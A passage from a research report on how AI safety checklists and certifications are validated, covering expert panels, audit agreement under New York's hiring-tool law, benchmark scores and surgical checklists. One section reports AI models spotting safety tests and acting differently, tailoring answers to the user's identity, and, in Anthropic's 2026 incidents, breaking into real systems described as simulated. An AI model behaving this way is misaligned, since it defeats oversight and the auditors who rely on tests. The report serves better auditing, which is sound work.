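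The 2023 survey had the opposite problem, because its respondents were prominent in a small field and the researchers probably knew many of them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they were likely to favour experts they knew, and that people from aviation, nuclear power and safety engineering could have contributed. Laboratory staff agreed with the statements more than other respondents, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. Laboratory staff may instead have recognised their employers' practices, from which many of the statements came.

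The difference is also less certain than it looks. The statistical test treated every rating as independent, but each person supplied about 45 of them, and ratings from one person tend to resemble each other. This makes a small group of people look much larger than it is.

On some individual statements, the groups differed in the opposite direction. Laboratory staff were less supportive than other respondents of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (1.4 against 1.9). They were also less supportive of notifying a government before deploying a powerful system, rating it 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 among civil society respondents. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 25 people from laboratories and 13 in each of the other two groups, only a very large difference could have been. These practices would burden a laboratory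 the most, so a checklist's author would want a larger panel before concluding that the groups agree.

No study in the table recruited people as patients, customers or members of the public. This matters most for the Canada Protocol, which includes an item on whether a system could embarrass or stigmatise its users. Someone who has used a crisis service could judge that at least as well as a technology specialist.

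### What the respondents found missing

Schuett and colleagues asked respondents what was missing from their list of 50 practices, and the respondents suggested another 50. Some were variations on existing statements, but only two came from more than one person: a review board inside the laboratory, and a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and help it instead. By the logic of capture-recapture, so little overlap suggests that further respondents would have named more. The researchers published the suggestions, but nobody rated them, so the well-known results cover only the researchers' original list.

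The robustness survey revealed one clear omission, which a review of 74 studies had missed. Two of the 128 respondents pointed out that none of the 43 requirements dealt with outside suppliers. The researchers added a requirement on models, data, software and services from other organisations, but it never received a rating. It may be among the most useful on the list, because it is the one that best fits Anthropic's incidents of 2026, which involved an outside partner's misconfigured test environment.

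Mörch and colleagues gave their panel less opportunity to find gaps, because participants were not asked to create content, "but only to agree on content". Alaga and colleagues, who wrote their seven grading criteria without a panel, warn that the criteria are unlikely to be exhaustive, but a grader has no way to tell what is missing.

In the SaferAI assessment, nearly every developer scored close to zero for having a process to discover unknown kinds of risk. This is a fair criticism of the frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues describe no comparable search for criteria that their own list might lack.

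### Trying the list on real work

ALTAI's pilot is the clearest case in which intended users tried a draft and the authors revised it in response. But when Charles Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed the tool in 2023, they saw a gap between its high-level principles and the practical help developers need.

Owotogbe and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, but it tested the questionnaire rather than the requirements. They acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. One requirement is that an audit should state when a person must review a result and whether that person can stop the system. At a bank, two auditors could both follow this requirement while one requires a person to approve every payment and the other only payments above £50,000.

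Mörch and colleagues asked their 16 panellists whether AI developers and mental health professionals would use the Canada Protocol. For developers, three said yes and 13 were unsure. For mental health professionals, two said yes, three said no and 11 were unsure. The panellists rated the checklist's relevance at 4.06 out of 5 on average, and the researchers call it the "first validated instrument of its kind in AI Ethics". But the panellists rated the list as a whole, and their rating doesn't show that an app developer would understand the items or be able to answer them.

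In the 2023 survey, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" to a statement about enterprise risk management, which means managing all of a company's risks together instead of department by department. Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know the concept or the two standards listed as examples, and say they should have explained it better. A small trial might have caught the problem. If experts in AI governance were confused, the staff who have to supply an auditor with evidence could be too.

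Updating a list can conflict with using it to measure progress. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so they can compare a company's scores from year to year, but a fixed list grows less complete as models gain abilities. AIUC instead revises AIUC-1 every quarter, which keeps the content current but makes a pass this year hard to compare with one last year. Evidence about an older version also may not apply to the new one.

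The table below answers the six questions for each of the nine instruments. "Not reported" means that the developers do not appear to have described the step publicly, although they may have taken it.

| Instrument | Construct and use defined? | Source of items | Outsiders rated relevance? | Missing content sought? | Tested with users? | Revalidated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Seven requirements, for any AI system | Commission's expert group | Not item by item | Through pilot feedback | Yes, in a pilot | Not reported since 2020 |
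| Canada Protocol | Ethical risks of AI in mental health care | Earlier reports and guides | Yes, 16 experts | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Owoyemi's clinical checklist | Introduction of AI in clinical settings | 20 studies | Yes, 35 professionals | Through comments | Not reported | Not reported |
| AGI practices survey | Good practice at AGI laboratories | Laboratories, literature and colleagues | 51 experts rated agreement | Yes, but nobody rated the additions | Not reported | Not reported |
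| Grading rubric | Quality of a safety framework | Three authors | Not reported | Authors warn of gaps | Only an invented example | Not reported |
| SaferAI assessment | Risk management in written frameworks | One earlier paper | Not reported | Not reported | Its authors graded 12 frameworks | Method kept fixed |
| Robustness requirements | Audits of robustness, for any AI system | 74 studies | 128 people rated agreement | Yes, but nobody rated the addition | Only the questionnaire | Not reported |
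| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents | Specialists and older frameworks | Not reported | Not reported | Auditors use it, but no study reported | Quarterly updates, no study reported |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of AI companies | The institute's staff | Reviewers grade companies, not indicators | Not reported | Reviewers use it, but no study reported | New editions, no study reported |

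The 2023 survey was meant to support the development of best practices, and nobody has to pass it. The rubric is a proposal for others to build on. Either becomes open to criticism when someone cites it as proof that a later checklist is complete.

### What a score of 18% depends on

Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve safety frameworks scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They marked the frameworks on 65 criteria, using a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". They call their benchmark aspirational, so the median does not mean that developers are doing 18% of what safety requires.

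They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This is good evidence against the claim that better commitments are impossible, because a competitor has already published each of them. It is weaker evidence that one company could keep them all at once. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion tends to select those where the graders were most generous.

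The weights affect the ranking. Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company each count for a quarter of the overall score, and the authors weighted the criteria within each quarter by their own view of what matters. If governance did not count, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and the Emirati company G42 would drop from third place to fifth. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. This could have affected the result even without favouritism, because people who help to write a document are likely to include what they think a good one should contain.

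Alaga and colleagues grade each criterion separately, so they don't have to choose weights. They suggest that experts could give the grades in a Delphi study with a workshop between rounds. They warn that participants might move towards the views of "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. The workshop makes this more likely because it ends the panel's anonymity. They say expert consensus would be only weak evidence that a framework is effective, and they prefer controlled experiments and case studies where these exist.

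The SaferAI criteria cover what a company has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well by committing to a capability threshold that is far too high, or to an outside audit by a firm with little expertise. The score is therefore evidence about the promises in a document, and a low score is a fair reason to ask a company for more detail.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

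All these lists would be easier to judge against an independent statement of what AI safety should cover. The largest candidate is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through referrals, 163 took part. The other 109 or so panelists presumably came through professional networks or the form, so about 40% of the panel may have sought out the study or heard of it from a contact. Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may worry about AI more than most experts do.

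Among those who reported their employer, 45% worked at universities and only nine people, or 4%, at companies that build the most advanced models. Four-fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all of them, which is good retention for a long survey. Between rounds, panellists saw the spread of ratings and each other's anonymous comments.

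Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each one they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. This method preserves uncertainty that a single rating would hide, since an expert can say that a risk will probably do moderate harm but has a one in ten chance of being disastrous. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would take no new measures and then assuming "pragmatic" ones. The five risks with the highest average severity under the first assumption were:

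| Risk | Experts with relevant knowledge | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% |

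The order within the table means little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changed. With pragmatic measures, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. These figures are averages of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

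Saeri and colleagues do not compare company employees with academics or civil society, and nine people from the leading developers would have been too few for a reliable comparison. But specialists did differ from the full panel on overreliance on AI. It ranked eighth when everyone could choose three top concerns from the whole list, but twentieth among the specialists who rated its severity. Specialists may know that the harm is usually limited, or the wider panel may have been thinking of harms that the severity scale measures poorly. Specialists also disagreed among themselves about other risks, especially about how likely misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power were to end in catastrophe.

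The panel agreed more about who should act. It gave most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share to fall exactly on it. Saeri and colleagues give that minimum as 60% in their methods and 50% in their supplement, so anyone relying on a borderline result should recalculate it from the public data.

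### Could the 24 risks define the domain?

The study could be used to check a checklist's priorities. If an audit of an advanced model has no item on dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks, whoever wrote it should have to explain why. Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk and rarely justify leaving out others, so it would be useful to ask developers about such omissions.

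The study by Saeri and colleagues is much less suitable as a test of completeness, because the panel did not choose the 24 risks. They came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which some of the same researchers had built, so a risk missing from the repository would not have been rated. Adopting a ready-made list can also create a mismatch with the rating scale. The repository includes harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale described only harm to people, institutions, property and the environment. Experts struggled to rate this category, and Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main figures.

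Many of the categories are also unsuitable for a certificate. For example, an auditor cannot establish that competition between states is under control by inspecting one company. The scale is a poor guide to smaller decisions too. If an agent wrongly paid out £500,000, the study would class the loss as minor, but it would be a disaster for the employee who bought the agent. The bank would find the ratings by industry more useful. In those, the experts considered finance highly vulnerable to fraud, security flaws and failures of AI systems.

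The study is fairly independent of the checklists, but not completely. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and Cristian Trout of AIUC were both on the panel, although two people among 272 could hardly have changed the results. The shared list of risks matters more. A checklist writer who takes items from the repository and then cites this Delphi study in support would be comparing the repository with itself. Asking experts to name risks before they see any list would be a more independent test.

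## Do auditors agree, and do higher scores go with safer systems?

A checklist could cover every risk of a bank's customer-service agent and still lead to a certificate of little use. Another auditor might give the same agent very different marks, or agents with high marks might go on to lose as much money as agents with low ones. To check for these problems, researchers need marks from several auditors and records of what the agents did afterwards, and they have collected very little of either for AI.

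### Two reviews of the same audits

No published study seems to have had several auditors independently score the same AI system with the same checklist and reported how often their scores matched. The closest evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results.

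The city department that enforces the law reviewed 32 of these published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If each problem was in a different audit, and the problem the city found was among the state's 17, the two reviews agreed on 16 of the 32 audits, for a kappa of about 0.06, hardly better than chance. Agreement would be higher if some audits had several problems.

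The Comptroller blamed the department's procedures, because department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. This kind of disagreement is probably the easiest to reduce, since the department only needed to follow the guide it already had.

Raters can disagree even when they follow a guide. In *Reproducibility of radiomics quality score* (2023), D'Antonoli and colleagues had raters apply a quality checklist to 33 papers on software that finds patterns in medical scans. Agreement on the total score was poor to moderate. A published paper should be easier to score than a working system, because every rater sees the same evidence.

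### One formula with two answers

The main calculation in Local Law 144 seems to leave little room for disagreement. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

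Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) collected 116 of these audits, by 11 organisations. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the law defines the ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. This usually happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The law also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this invented example, the auditor has to decide whether such a group can still be the comparison:

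| Group | Applicants | Selected | Ratio if C can be the comparison | Ratio if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 300 (50%) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| B | 385 | 154 (40%) | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C | 15 | 9 (60%) | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Using the same data and correct arithmetic, one auditor would put group B well below the 0.8 threshold and the other exactly at it.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all these applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues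 could check might really be below 0.8, compared with 28% if these applicants resembled the rest.

These comparisons don't produce an agreement statistic, because the auditors examined different tools. Yearly repeat audits could have helped measure agreement if employers had switched auditors, but for almost all of the 13 reports with a counterpart from the following year, the same auditor wrote both.

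### Deciding that a rule does not apply

Someone has to decide whether a checklist item applies before anyone marks it. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for example because the tool's score counts for more than any other criterion. So two employers could use the same software in different ways, and only one would need an audit.

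For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a report might use no such tool or might have decided that the law didn't cover its tool. They call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

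This discretion can also make the published results look too good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives organisations some choice over which controls apply. Any study of agreement should therefore compare auditors' decisions about which items apply as well as their marks. Suppose one auditor skips the item on payment limits because a person supervises the bank's agent, and another auditor fails the agent on it. A study that compared only the items both auditors marked would miss this disagreement.

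An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that incentives can strongly affect what auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues sent engineers to measure pollution again after the auditors had left. Where each factory chose and paid its own auditor, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the engineers found that 59% did. In another group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution. A chimney reading leaves much less to judgement than a checklist item on "adequate human oversight". Nobody has repeated enough audits of AI systems to find out whether their auditors are more honest than the ones in Gujarat.

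### A rating that depends on the weakest mark

The way an assessor combines the marks can magnify small disagreements. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a prototype in which an outside assessor interviews everyone from a system's leaders to its users, and collects the system's data, code and documents. The assessor then gives each of 41 topics, from the system's purpose to its monitoring, one mark for how the team worked and one for the result. The possible marks are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading.

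These 82 marks determine a rating from 1 to 4 for each of five stages in the system's life:

1. The assessor did not have enough access.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets baseline expectations but not best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

A single lagging mark limits a stage's rating to 2, and a single basic mark limits it to 3. The whole system gets the rating of its lowest-rated stage, so good documentation can't offset a dangerous fault.

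But the rule also makes the overall rating sensitive to small marking errors. Suppose a system deserves at least an intermediate mark on all 82 items, and two assessors each wrongly give a basic mark 1% of the time, at random. They would agree on 98% of the individual marks, but each would give the system the top rating it deserves only 44% of the time (0.99⁸²), and their overall ratings would match only about half the time.

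Mistakes of that size seem likely because the levels often differ by a single word. A team gets a basic mark, for example, if it has used some of the relevant input from the people concerned, and an intermediate mark if it has used most of it. Three of the six experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed expected errors, and one cause they discussed was inconsistent judgement among assessors.

Kim and colleagues do not report testing whether assessors agree. Two members of the team tried the prototype on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people and found real problems. The company had built its tool under pressure to show that it was doing something with AI, and had hardly consulted the intended users. But the company had already abandoned the tool, so the people interviewed about it knew the outcome.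 The six experts judged the prototype broadly sound and usable after a presentation of about ten minutes.

The trials also did not test the scoring of results, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation. An assessor without that material would have to give the lowest rating under the prototype's rules. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study that follows organisations over time.

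### A developer that certified its own system

Self-certification has no second assessor whose judgement could differ from the first. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used the Fraunhofer catalogue to assess software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They rebuilt the old model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

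| | Old model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence in its answers | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for different races, sexes and ages | Unknown, because the images had no labels | Measured |

The catalogue was useful. The old model chose among four emotions, so a confidence of 27% was barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Its documentation included only accuracy, and Autischer and colleagues discovered the low confidence by running the model. An auditor who reads documents without testing the system could easily miss such a fault.

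They also chose the standards that the model had to meet, and another assessor could reasonably have failed it. They set the minimum accuracy at 60% and accepted a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups. They passed the model on fairness even though its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was 45.61%. They could not find more training images of elderly people, who were not the installation's main audience, but they acknowledge that other uses would require a solution.

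A second assessor might also have questioned whether 78.7% confidence is good. A well-calibrated model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, and this model was right only 68% of the time. The two accuracy figures also come from different collections of images, so part of the improvement may come from easier images.

Autischer and colleagues assessed reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions. They left out other dimensions with a similar level of risk because they ran out of time. They explain that their self-certification does not meet the legal requirements of the EU AI Act. It also provides little evidence about the installation, because they tested the model on labelled photographs, not on visitors watching the film.

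### What a higher safety score means

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems, since every model is tested on the same items and scored the same way. But a model can get a higher safety score without being safer. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues scored a large group of models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. On several of these benchmarks, including a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, the correlation with capability was around 0.8. A developer could report progress on safety after only making its model more capable.

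Because of this correlation with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded. The benchmark still has some value, since more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods. But they can also do more damage when they fail, so risk could rise along with the score.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the items in a benchmark belong together. It studies HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of these, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which leaves almost no differences between models to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%. The paper analyses how 81 models did on 398 of the HarmBench items.

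Their first test was whether a single tendency to refuse could explain the results. If it could, one number for each model, together with the properties of each item, should predict well which items the model passes. They fitted several statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the remaining 20%. Log-loss measures the error in the predictions, and the last column converts it into the probability that a statistical model typically gave to what actually happened:

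| Numbers used to describe each AI model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One (the best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three: direct requests, requests within longer scenarios, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven: one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

In all five repetitions, three numbers predicted better than one. The copyright items differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on what the model memorised. Without the copyright items, two numbers still predicted slightly better than one.

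The second test was whether models with the same overall refusal ability did equally well on each item, regardless of who built them. On 13 items, OpenAI's 21 models and Anthropic's 11 differed by more than chance would explain. When the researchers matched the models separately on direct requests, scenarios and copyright, only one such item remained. The apparent differences between the developers may therefore come mostly from combining different behaviours into one score, but Stewart and colleagues can't rule out real differences in particular areas. The groups were also small, models from one company resemble each other, and two language models judged all the answers.

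As Stewart and colleagues accept, a safety score can legitimately combine different things, so the first test doesn't show that the average is useless. But two models with the same average may fail in different ways, so a bank would be better off with separate scores. Neither test measured whether models that refuse more harmful requests in a benchmark do less harm in use.

### Certificates and incidents

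No published study appears to show that certified AI systems or companies have fewer or more incidents than uncertified ones. AI certificates are new, companies choose which incidents to disclose, and other ratings, such as SaferAI's, describe what developers have written.

Official complaints could serve as an outcome measure only if somebody records them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to New York's public hotline, 75% never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper. A researcher counting complaints would have found few, however much harm the tools had done.

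If certified vendors had fewer incidents, a bank could reasonably use the certificate to choose among vendors. But this wouldn't show that certification made those vendors safer, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Certified companies could also report more incidents than others without being less safe, if the standard makes them look for failures.

### A surgical checklist with two results

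The evidence is better for surgical checklists. Staff go through the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm details such as who the patient is and where the surgeon will cut. Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted such checklists (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

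| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 215,700 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Deaths almost halved in the eight hospitals of the first study, while the small fall in Ontario could easily be chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, a range that includes a modest benefit but not one as large as in the first study.

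One explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the items without doing what they required. Haynes and colleagues had worked with local teams to introduce the checklist, whereas Ontario's hospitals adopted it as the province began to publish how often they used it. The hospitals reported almost complete use, but such reports can be badly wrong. Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations on children for *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012). The hospital's records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut, but staff carried out four of the 13 items on average.

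This explanation is plausible, but a checklist's supporters could use it to dismiss any disappointing result. Other explanations are also possible. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, so something else may have improved at the same time. Their patients had also been dying about twice as often as Ontario's, which left more room for improvement. The Ontario study compared periods of only three months, which may have been too short for new habits to form.

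A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) avoided some of these problems by randomising the order in which surgical specialties started to use the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. This is evidence that the checklist can work, although the benefit may not be the same when a government requires every hospital to use it.

The same could happen with AI checklists. Suppose an item requires an employee to approve every large payment made by a bank's AI agent. At one bank the employee reads each request and calls the customer when something looks odd, while at another the employee approves 300 requests an hour. Both banks could truthfully report that a person approves every large payment, but only the first is likely to stop a fraud. Results from a careful pilot would therefore be weak evidence of what happens once insurers or regulators require the certificate.

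### When the model notices the test

Surgical staff may be more careful when somebody is watching, and some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to one of its safety tests with "I’d prefer if we were just honest about what’s happening". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

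Misbehaviour may also be getting harder to catch. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently as a result. But if it suspected this in almost every test, auditors would have very few tests in which it didn't to compare with the rest.

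Models can also respond to who is asking, according to *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce. Some programs that run AI agents put the user's email address into the text that the model reads, and models can recognise some authors from their writing style alone. When a model inferred that the user was a well-known AI researcher or worked for certain AI organisations, it could report less confidence in its own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The size of these effects depended on the model and the person.

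Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average. Answers to employees of AI laboratories tended to be more cautious, and the reasoning behind them was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do this.

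When a model suspects that it is being tested, an auditor can't correct for this by assuming that every result is slightly too good. The model might be more cautious, which would make it look safer than it is with ordinary users, or less suspicious of harmful requests, which would make it look more dangerous. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, models broke into real systems that their instructions described as simulated, so believing that a situation is only a test can evidently go with worse behaviour too.

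Suppose the bank's checklist has an item on whether the agent reveals one customer's account details to another. Two auditors log in with their firm's email addresses and each try 200 times to get these details, writing as security researchers would. The agent refuses every time. The item is clearly relevant and the auditors agree perfectly, but a fraudster would never write to the agent this way, and it might respond differently to a plausible message from a stranger.

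Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt was not convinced, because a random sample of real use does not let auditors anticipate new problems. Their disagreement matters less if auditors choose the method separately for each checklist item. Real conversations are good evidence about common failures, such as invented refund policies, but a request for help with a biological weapon may never appear in a sample, so auditors have to stage it.

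Researchers at Anthropic say that how much a staged failure matters depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. For their main examples, they chose transcripts in which the model did not mention being evaluated. This is a sensible precaution, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

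## How could a certification checklist be validated better?

Researchers in medicine and engineering have remedies for most of the faults in AI checklists, though nobody seems to have applied all of them to one list. The table below lists these remedies in order, with rough cost estimates for a list of about 50 items and two panels of 20 people. The real costs could easily be double.

| Step | Reason | Rough cost |
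|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim that the certificate will make | Nobody can judge coverage without knowing the claim | 1 person-week |
| 2. Analyse the hazards and collect incident records | Experts who see a draft list first tend to discuss the draft | 2 person-months |
| 3. Recruit at least two separate panels and publish members' interests | Colleagues can agree because they share a blind spot or an employer | 1 person-month |
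| 4. Give both panels the same review of the evidence | Otherwise they vote from habit and memory | 6 person-weeks |
| 5. Fix the scale, threshold and stopping rule, then vote | Organisers can't move the line after they see the votes | 3 person-months, half of it panellists' time |
| 6. Publish dissent and rejected items | Buyers can see what nearly made the list | 1 person-week |
| 7. Interview auditors while they apply the items | Two auditors can read the same words differently | 1 person-month |
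| 8. Test the list on incidents its authors have not seen | Authors can fit a list to incidents they know | 6 person-weeks |
| 9. Decide which events will trigger a new validation | AI systems don't change on a schedule | 1 or 2 days a month |

The total is a little over ten person-months, plus the upkeep in step 9.

### One item, nine steps

Suppose a draft checklist for advanced models includes the item "The developer tests for dangerous capabilities before release". Most experts would approve of it, but a developer could satisfy it by asking the model a few questions about dangerous topics the day before release.

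The organisers start with the claim. They decide to certify that a developer "has competently checked whether this model can break into computer networks". This is much narrower than "safe", but experts can compare items with it. The item becomes:

> Before release, the developer tests whether the model can break into protected computer networks.

The hazard analysis then shows that release is too late. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, traced ways in which a model that only a company's own staff use could still cause severe harm. In one of them, the model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the gap. Developers' own policies also go beyond a single test before launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes evaluations during training, before deployment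 and after it. So the organisers add a second sentence:

> The developer repeats the tests during training, before staff start to use the model, before public release and after every major upgrade.

The organisers recruit one panel from people who build AI models and another from people who attack or defend networks for a living. Before they see the draft checklist, both panels write down what they would want a developer to check. They also get the same short evidence review, which might mention the tests in which GPT-4 leaked email addresses only after testers had shown it examples. Panellists who read about those tests will want to know how hard testers tried to make a model fail.

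The organisers have announced a five-point scale, on which the top two points count as support, and a threshold of 75% in each panel. They propose that testers must "elicit the model's full capabilities". In this invented vote, 17 of the 20 security specialists support the phrase, but only 11 of the 20 builders do, because nobody can prove that a test reached a model's full capabilities. After reading each other's arguments, the panels vote on something an auditor can check:

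> The tests run with the model's refusals switched off, with the tools it will have when deployed, and with at least as much computing time as a customer could buy.

Now 19 specialists and 15 builders are in favour, so the wording passes. The organisers also report that it would have failed among the builders at a threshold of 80%, and they publish the five opponents' main reason, the cost to small firms. A proposal to have an outside team repeat the tests failed in both panels, so the organisers add it to the public list of rejected items.

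Next, a researcher sits with several auditors as they assess the same developer and asks them to explain each mark. One accepts a slide summarising the results, while another asks for the logs. They also disagree about whether a network with an outdated firewall is "protected". The organisers replace "protected computer networks" with "a fully patched company network" and tell auditors to check the logs of a random sample of runs.

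Suppose the authors finished the list before Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of 2026. Judged against those incidents, the item does badly, because the break-ins happened during the kind of test it requires. The list needs another item:

> Before each series of tests, someone other than the supplier of the test environment confirms that it has no connection to outside systems.

Once the organisers have revised the list in this way, those incidents are no longer a fair test of it, so the next version will need new ones.

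The organisers could choose as the trigger the first model that breaks into every test network. A buyer would then learn very little from a test for the ability, and the certificate would need items on what restrains the model. Even the revised items have a limit from the start, because a developer can test competently, find a dangerous ability and release the model anyway. The certificate is accurate only because its claim is restricted to the search for dangerous abilities.

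### What ACCORD and DELPHISTAR require

Two guidelines set out what researchers should report about a panel. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items, 21 of them on methods, for any study that uses a formal method to reach consensus on a health topic. Researchers should report how they chose the panellists, what evidence they gave them, how they defined consensus and why, and which items they changed or removed during the study. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, which has 38 items and covers only Delphi studies.

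Both teams used a Delphi study to choose the items, and the results differ on matters that would be important for an AI checklist:

| What researchers should report | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR (75% support needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Panellists' conflicts of interest | Yes | No, part of an item on competence that got 73% |
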